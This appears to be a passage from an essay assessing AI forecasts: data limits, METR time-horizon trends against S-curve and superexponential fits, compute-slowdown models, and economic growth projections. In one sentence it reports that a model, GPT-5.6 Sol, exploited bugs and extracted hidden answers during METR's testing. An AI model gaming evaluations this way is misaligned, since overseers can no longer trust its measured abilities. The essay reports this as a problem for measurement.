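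Forethought's main reply is that models could learn from far less text than they do now. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 150 million words, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 180,000 times as many. People also learn from sight and touch, so the comparison exaggerates how inefficiently the model learns, but it suggests that models need trillions of tokens because of present methods rather than the nature of language. Forethought expects AI systems to help find better methods. Until someone finds them, the argument shows only that the data limit can be overcome, not when that will happen.

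### Scoring the forecasts

The largest training sets that developers have disclosed, or that outsiders have estimated, come mostly from Epoch AI's list, which runs to August 2025:

| Model | Date | Training text (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.4 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 |
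| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 |

The list also gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with no explanation. That is more than six times the entry for a smaller OpenAI model released on the same day, so it's probably best to ignore the figure.

The 2022 forecast's central estimate of the supply of high-quality text was 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. Llama 3's training set passed that in April 2024, almost exactly when predicted. Growth was then supposed to slow sharply because there would be little text left to add. Instead, the largest disclosed training set more than doubled within a year, when Qwen3's passed even the top of the estimated range, about 21 trillion tokens. Some of Qwen3's text was synthetic, but Llama 3's training set was already large enough to show that the central estimate was too low.

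It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, whose window runs until 2032. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about a ninth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens, or a third of the estimate's lower bound. If training sets resumed growing 2.5-fold a year from that size, they would reach the estimated stock in late 2028, close to the forecast's central date. But disclosed training sets have hardly grown since April 2025, and Epoch AI's 3.7-fold yearly growth rate covers the years before that.

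This pause has at least two possible explanations. Developers may be short of text worth adding, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* suggests when it calls data, not compute, the bottleneck. Or they may get more from reinforcement learning than from another 30 trillion tokens. The size of the training sets can't distinguish the two explanations, and several of the leading American developers don't publish theirs.

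It may never be clear whether the forecast was right. A training set could exceed 300 trillion tokens but be mostly synthetic, leaving plenty of human text unused. Or developers could switch to other sources so early that they never use all the human text. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would likely adopt alternatives in time.

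## Are AI capabilities growing exponentially or levelling off?

A forecaster who knows how many chips and how much power and text developers will have must still estimate how capable their models will be. The most widely cited record of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and measures their time horizons, which have grown roughly exponentially since 2019.

### How METR measures a time horizon

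METR gives each model a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks, and uses their average time as the length of the task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If β is 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). A model with a one-hour horizon then completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

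A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of h against release date for the models that were the best of their time, and fits a straight line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the estimate with 228 tasks instead of 170:

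| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 15 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 24 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 48 hours |

The last column extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, to the release of GPT-6 Astra. According to press reports of METR's latest results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, a working week. The trend with the shortest record has therefore come closest so far. Longer records gave better forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, but their model assumes a constant average rate of change, and AI progress seems to have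 sped up around 2024.

The pace may slow again. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of developers' compute spending. Raising that share from almost nothing can bring rapid gains, but only once. Faisal reports that METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is longer than 89 days, but the tasks have changed again, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

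### The Wharton S-curve

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues, who include researchers at the Wharton business school, argued that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well. They took 15 of the leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing of the rise. The fitted curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. An S-curve is at half its ceiling there, and the best models of the time had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the curve levels off at around 200 minutes.

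The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. In minutes, these are typical misses of about 5 and 18. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimises squared errors in its logarithm. The choice makes an enormous difference to which models count:

| Error in the fitted curve | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
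|---|---|---|
| 10% too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) | 299 | 0.009 |
| 100% too high for GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) | 29 | 0.48 |

When a curve is fitted to time horizons in minutes, a small miss on the newest model adds ten times as much to the fitting error as a twofold miss on GPT-4. When the curve is fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, the miss on GPT-4 adds about 50 times as much as the miss on the newest model. A curve fitted to minutes can therefore be badly wrong about early models while adding almost nothing to the fitting error, and the five models from 2025 largely determine its shape. Their horizons rose from 56 to 173 minutes in nine months, along a roughly straight line. The middle of an S-curve is also nearly straight, so an S-curve fitted to these points will tend to have its inflection somewhere in mid-2025.

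METR didn't fit its curve to minutes, so the curve was bound to look worse on a test in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to.

They also proposed a model with an explanation behind it, in which overall capability is the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes from training ever larger models on ever more text. Reasoning ability comes from later training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve, with fitted inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth in base ability was already slowing when reasoning arrived and kept the total rising.

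Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves, with inflection points evenly spaced in time, grows exponentially at first, slows as the curves level off one after another, and stops growing after the last one does. Growth can continue only if someone invents another technology that multiplies the product by a new S-curve. They read METR's trend as a forecast that such breakthroughs will keep coming, which fairly describes what extrapolating it assumes.

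However, the evidence that the two components follow S-curves is weak. The model's error was 204 with S-curves and 2,875 with exponentials. But if reasoning contributes nothing, the exponential version reduces to a single exponential like METR's, whose error was only 340. An error eight times as large must come from the fitting procedure, which maximised the likelihood of the task results instead of minimising this error, so it is little evidence about the shape of progress.

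### What later models scored

Later models soon passed the S-curve's ceiling:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
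| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The first four values are from METR's January table. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its method, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used until the autumn. It has since added much longer tasks.

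In December 2025, before the Wharton paper appeared, METR published a time horizon for Opus 4.5 of 289 minutes on the old tasks, well above the S-curve's ceiling. The confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone couldn't refute the S-curve, but results from the 2026 models did. Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in its "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame".

That is a little harsh, because Ge and colleagues said they were not making a rigorous forecast but showing how fragile the exponential forecast was, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their two-ability model also agreed with METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026, when that trend implied a horizon of five or six hours. Both forecasts were too low. The exponential forecast did turn out to be fragile, since its doubling time depends so much on the starting date, but it underestimated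 growth.

The exact horizons are uncertain even below 16 hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) judged that correcting errors in task lengths might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so a 30% cut equals less than two months of growth, and a 60% cut about five. Such errors could hide a slowdown only if they kept growing from one model to the next.

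Cheating can also make time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

### Faster than exponential growth

In the opposite dispute, critics accused forecasters of expecting too much acceleration. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. One of the forecasts behind it allowed for time horizons that grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

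If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take 10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. However large n gets, that never exceeds 10D, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. A physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out in June 2025 that such a curve makes the starting horizon almost irrelevant. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, and the target is tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours):

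| Horizon at the start | Months to reach the target, exponential | Months to reach the target, 10% faster each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 22 |
| 3.6 seconds | 69 | 34 |
| 3.6 thousandths of a second | 109 | 38 |

A model that starts out a million times less capable reaches the target only 16 months later, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on the measurements. Titotal also argued that the published curve fitted METR's past data poorly.

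Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, admitted several mistakes, including a misleading graph, but defended the shape of the curve. If AI systems ever outperform people at tasks of every length, their time horizon must at some point become infinite, which an exponential never does. He also argued that going from one-year to two-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one-month to two-month tasks. Both arguments are reasonable, but they don't establish the 10% figure or show that the speed-up has already begun.

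METR's data can't yet show whether the doubling time of AI models' time horizons is constant or shrinking. Doublings took about 113 days on average between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and about 97 days between Opus 4.5 and Astra. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the second average would have been about 85 days. The observed 97 days is between that and the 113 days expected if the doubling time were constant, and the uncertainty in Opus 4.5's time horizon alone is large enough to be consistent with both.

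*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his forecast for an intelligence explosion later but returned it to 2027 in November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would rapidly improve their successors. No curve fitted to time horizons, including METR's, can show by itself that this will happen.

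### What if compute grows more slowly?

Time horizons grew while computing power was also growing exponentially, and shortages of chips or money could slow that growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much this would delay progress. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. In the first equation, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In the second equation, experiments improve the algorithms, and a larger b means new ideas get harder to find more quickly.

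When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/b times that rate. If F is a power law with exponent γ, and both kinds of compute grow at rate g, then

growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/b) × g

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. An earlier study of OpenAI estimated λ/b at about 0.95. With those values, the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year when compute grows fourfold, which is close to METR's long-run figure. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes more than 13 months to double instead of just under seven.

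A projection based on OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028, puts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens during the slow years. A one-week horizon at 50% success is delayed by two years, or by seven if extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the results for the largest models in the two families weakly suggest.

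Horizons have since grown faster than the model allows. Even without a slowdown, it implied a one-week horizon around the start of 2028, more than a year after Astra's release. Doubling every 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth a year, which would require compute to grow more than 13-fold a year in the model. Even Anthropic's capacity has grown only about fivefold. Something else must have contributed, such as the shift to reinforcement learning. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that research labour, human or artificial, doesn't limit algorithmic progress, so their model can't describe a speed-up from AI systems doing the research.

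The model's dates now look too late, but it remains a useful warning about extending the recent trend. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach one month around April 2027 if whatever sped up progress continues.

### A second measure of capability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model an ability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, fitted so that the difference between them predicts the model's score on that benchmark as closely as possible. Models that score near the top on easy benchmarks can still be compared on harder ones, so the index has no fixed maximum.

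The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's internal version, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points implies one every 3.7 months. The 3.7-month figure nearly matches METR's latest estimate, but the check is only partly independent because the rule was derived from the models METR had tested.

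The index rises in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially, and both describe the same models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this leaves no factual answer to whether AI is improving exponentially. No measure of AI capability has equal steps, the way each extra degree on a thermometer means the same amount of extra heat. Nobody can show that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks is as big an improvement as going from one-week to two-week tasks.

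Whether AI progress appears exponential or seems to level off can depend on what is measured. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right has about an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing 138 steps, and at 99.75%, 277 steps. Task length doubles each time even as accuracy per step levels off. Ge and colleagues cite research on this effect in real models.

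Forecasters can still check whether a measure has departed from its own trend, and recent departures have been upward. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, after an investigation inside Anthropic, estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence from public models is less clear, since it also fits a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

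### Forecasting what AI can't do yet

All these trends describe work that models can already do at least sometimes. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts extrapolation for such tasks but argues that it fails for tasks that AI can't do at all. In a 2016 article, the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do and didn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed in an influential economics paper that computers could do only what a programmer could write out as rules, which machine learning soon disproved.

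Erdil would estimate the difficulty of a task from the human brain instead. By his figures, the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which adds up to 10^24 over the first 30 years of life. Developers can already match both figures, but they lack a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's. Evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find one, and AI developers have used perhaps 10^30 so far. If the search is equally likely to end at any order of magnitude between those two, increasing the developers' total a thousandfold by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 orders of magnitude, for a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% because the model could be wrong, but then says the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

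The 10% figure depends on spreading the odds evenly over 15 orders of magnitude, and there is no evidence for or against doing so. An earlier forecast shows how such estimates can fail. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report on "biological anchors". She estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI from several comparisons, ranging from the computation one human brain does in a lifetime to all the computation done by evolution. She then used trends in chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to forecast when someone could afford that much compute. Her median date was about 2050.

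It is too early to check the date Cotra forecast, but we can check her inputs, and the largest error was in algorithmic efficiency. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, which means it would fall at most about sixfold in five years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, or more than 500-fold in five years. Their estimate is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its range gives 28-fold over the same period. Cotra's assumptions about chip prices and spending were much closer.

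Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040 in 2022. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that some of the evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. The date in her anchors-based forecast depended on extrapolated trends, although the anchors made it look as though it rested on biology, and one badly chosen trend could move it by decades.

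### What the measures leave out

A 50% horizon is a low standard of reliability, and most employers would want something closer to 99%. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only about four hours. METR doesn't estimate horizons for 99% success, which would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with full instructions and a clear criterion for success, and they require no knowledge of a company's history or existing code. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in two hours, since someone who knew the project might take far less time.

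In 2026 OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its own researchers give to AI agents. Between March and the autumn, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these two pairs of figures gives a rough idea of the horizons:

| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
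| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These figures are illustrative, because only the autumn 50% horizon lies within the measured range of two to eight hours, and both 80% horizons lie far below it. They suggest that the agents got much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. After correcting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts based on Epoch AI's index and METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long.

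Naam concludes that real capability is growing much more slowly than the famous charts imply. That is true of the 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon in the table rose 2.6-fold in about seven months, equivalent to doubling every five months. The figures may also understate progress, because researchers give harder tasks to agents they have learned to trust. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

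Horizons can be far shorter outside software. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on software and two minutes on making coffee in the real world. If horizons double every 3.6 months, those for screen-based tasks would reach today's software level in about two years. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with less data.

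Work that requires judgement may not follow the same trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended METR's tests to cover more of this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which would explain why models do worse on work that requires judgement. Because none of the evaluations were useful, there is no trend in designing them to extrapolate, and progress could come suddenly or after a long wait.

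New tests can make AI look much weaker than old ones do. According to the *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR's tasks were nearly too easy for the best models. But that November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long, realistic jobs in 11 fields. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best model completed only 12% of the jobs and that every model scored zero in law. Some scores were low because safety filters made models refuse tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a later rise could partly reflect looser filters rather than greater ability.

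## What do past growth rates say about AI-driven economic growth?

More capable AI won't necessarily make the economy grow faster, and economic history supports two opposite forecasts. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870 despite a series of major inventions, which suggests AI won't change the rate. But growth in world output has accelerated over the last 10,000 years, suggesting AI could speed it up further.

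### A century and a half at 2%

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) plots American income per person since the late nineteenth century against a line that rises 2% a year. Income fell far below the line in the Great Depression and recovered during the Second World War, but otherwise it has stayed close to it. In that time Americans adopted electric light, the car, antibiotics and the internet.

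Computers are the strongest precedent against expecting AI to raise growth. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet income kept growing at about the same rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title largely on this history.

Jones also suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing down. If so, the economy does not return to 2% growth by itself. Someone who extends the trend to 2100, when Americans would be about four times as rich as now, is assuming that inventions as important as electricity will keep arriving. AI might be the next one needed to sustain the trend.

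### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy starts from a much longer record. Growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and then only a few hundred years to reach 3%. A simple formula describes this kind of acceleration:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is output, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially. If b is positive, growth speeds up as output rises. Starting from today's output Y(0) and growth rate g, the solution is

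Y(t) = Y(0)/(1 − bgt)^(1/b)

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero after 1/(bg) years, when output becomes infinite. With b at 0.5 and growth at 3%, that takes 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years:

| Years from now | Growth rate | Output (today = 1) | Output at a constant 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 12% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 | 6.0 |
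| 65 | 120% | 1,600 | 7.0 |

With the same b, growth takes 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, another 600 years to reach 3%, and another 60 to reach 30%. The first two periods match Davidson's description well, so the third is hard to dismiss.

The formula must fail before it reaches infinity, because the world contains a finite amount of matter and energy. But economists take seriously its predictions for the last decade or so before it fails. Davidson calls growth above 30% a year explosive. At that rate, output doubles in less than three years.

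Michael Kremer's argument that more people produce more ideas also explains the acceleration. If better technology also lets the land feed more people, the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. In 1993, Kremer found that it roughly was for most of history. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the largest region, Eurasia and Africa combined, had the most advanced technology, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This comparison doesn't depend on estimates of ancient output, but it covers only a few regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

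Robin Hanson (2000) fitted the long-run growth record with a series of exponential modes instead of one accelerating curve. In his account, the modes were hunting, farming and industry, and each new mode grew at least about a hundred times faster than the one before. He concluded that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with output doubling in days. The evidence is weak because he was extrapolating from only two transitions.

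David Roodman (2020) fitted a version of the accelerating formula to world output since 10,000 BC, and his curve reaches infinity by 2047. With b at 0.5, a curve that reaches infinity by then would already have been growing by about 7% a year in 2020, but the world economy has been growing at less than half that rate.

### Old data and a recent slowdown

Economists estimate world output in 5000 BC by multiplying a rough guess at population by an assumed income close to subsistence, so the early part of the historical output series is mostly a population estimate. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the data are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from slow growth followed by one jump at the Industrial Revolution. If growth jumped only once, there is no accelerating trend to extrapolate.

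World output growth has also slowed in the period with the best data, from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% recently. A forecaster in the 1960s who used the formula with b at 0.5 would have expected infinite output within 40 years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a similar forecast for population, and their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth has been slowing since the late 1960s.

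The period of past growth that experts are shown may influence their forecasts too. Davidson describes a survey in which every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900–2000 but nothing earlier, and had not mentioned AI.

### Why the acceleration stopped and how AI could restart it

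In Davidson's explanation, the feedback between ideas and population broke down from about 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer led to extra people.

Firms could still turn output into machines, but each extra machine adds less when there is nobody new to use it. Growth then depended on the number of researchers, which rose as populations grew and more people went into research. That number had to keep rising just to keep growth steady, because ideas were getting harder to find. Davidson considers stagnation plausible too, because population growth is expected to slow further this century.

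AI could restart the acceleration in growth because a company can turn output directly into machine labour. A developer can copy a trained model onto every new chip, whereas a person takes about twenty years to raise and educate. If an economy doubles both its equipment and its machine workers, output roughly doubles. If some of the extra output funds research, technology also improves and output more than doubles.

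Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate that economic growth would accelerate even if doubling equipment and workers raised output by only about 60%, with better technology making up the rest. The calculation allows for ideas getting harder to find, but it assumes that AI can do practically everything people do.

They also give an argument that needs no new technology. In a standard growth model, output can grow by more than 30% a year if building a machine worker costs less than

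s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate that a chip able to match the brain's calculations would cost about $15,000 per worker, which makes explosive growth possible with a savings rate of 20%, an ordinary figure. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. If it is ten times higher, a machine worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, while falling chip prices would make it more favourable.

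Both arguments rely on a mechanism rather than the historical curve, so the objection about ancient data does not apply to them. But they depend on AI replacing almost all human labour, which has no precedent.

### Weak links

If AI can do most tasks but not all of them, the remaining tasks limit output, as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain. Economists call these tasks weak links. Kremer developed the idea in another 1993 paper and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

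Take a firm in which ten people each do one of ten equally important tasks. Machines then take over some of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them for free. The effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on whether the people whose tasks disappear can help with the others:

| Tasks automated | Elasticity 0.5, people stay put | Elasticity 0.5, people move | Elasticity 0.3, people stay put | Elasticity 0.3, people move |
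|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 10 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

In the second column, unlimited free work on half of the tasks only doubles output. Automating the ninth task alone also doubles output, from 5 to 10. Most of the benefit comes at the end, so someone watching the early stages would see little sign of it.

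Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, illustrate the effect with an elasticity of 0.3 and people who stay put. If tasks that account for a share v of the economy become free and unlimited, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − v))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would add less than 1% to output at an elasticity of 0.3, and 2% at 0.5. If machines took over all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by about 19%.

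Erdil and Besiroglu use an elasticity of 0.5 and let workers move to the tasks that aren't automated. Under these assumptions, automating 90% of an economy's tasks raises output 100-fold, compared with 2.7-fold under the assumptions in Jones and Tonetti's illustration, and neither pair disputes the other's arithmetic.

People do change jobs over a few decades, and Jones and Tonetti's longer simulations allow for this. The evidence probably favours their view of the elasticity between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour in the United States. Some of that ease comes from firms automating more tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower.

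Even the 19% could be large if it arrived quickly. Over ten years, it would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the long-run rate of 2%. Spread over forty years, it would add less than half a point a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

### What the forecasts assume

The economist Daron Acemoglu produced the best-known low forecast in 2024. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would take over by the average saving on each. He assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for just under a quarter of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With savings of about 14% on each, productivity would rise by less than 0.7% over the decade, or under 0.1 points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and got 0.7 points a year,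 about ten times as much. Acemoglu's method is sound for small changes, but it relies on the assumption that AI's abilities will stay limited.

In a paper that first appeared in 2015, William Nordhaus looked for early signs that computers were about to make economic growth explode. If they were, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be accumulating faster, and a rising share of income should be going to the owners of capital. He found that most of the signs he tested for were absent, and the few that were present implied a takeoff about a century away. His data end before modern AI, but one of the signs he found has since become stronger. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. Growth did not speed up as that share rose, so it is at best a very early sign.

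Jones and Tonetti estimate that if Americans had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had improved as fast as they did. This helps explain why computers didn't raise the growth rate, since faster machines add little if they keep doing the same few tasks. The estimate relies on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they used ChatGPT's research tool to judge which tasks firms had automated and when.

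They then simulated future growth with machines improving at two different rates. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work.

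In the slower simulation, the paths with complete and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for 75 years, so growth data from the early decades can't show which path the economy is on, just as early data on an S-curve can't show where it will level off. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, twice the actual rate. The results are also preliminary, since Jones's slides from May 2026 give 13% growth for 2040 in the faster simulation, compared with about 10% in the March paper.

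Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) produces far higher growth rates. In this model, investment buys computing power, which automates more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

The speed of automation explains much of that result. GATE's elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. With that value, the calculation used for the table of tasks implies that automating 30% of tasks raises output about 2.5-fold if workers can move to the remaining ones. That increase amounts to growth of 20% a year if it takes five years, but only 3% a year if it takes thirty.

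With its standard settings, GATE also predicts $25 trillion of investment in AI in 2025, whereas actual capital spending on AI was still approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Potlogea and Ho consider its forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. When they added obstacles to the model, such as uncertain investors and workers who can't change jobs, growth at 40% automation was still 12%. But the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists important omissions. The model treats physical tasks like mental ones, without the robots they would require, and leaves out most limits on energy supply and chip manufacturing. It also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would raise growth further.

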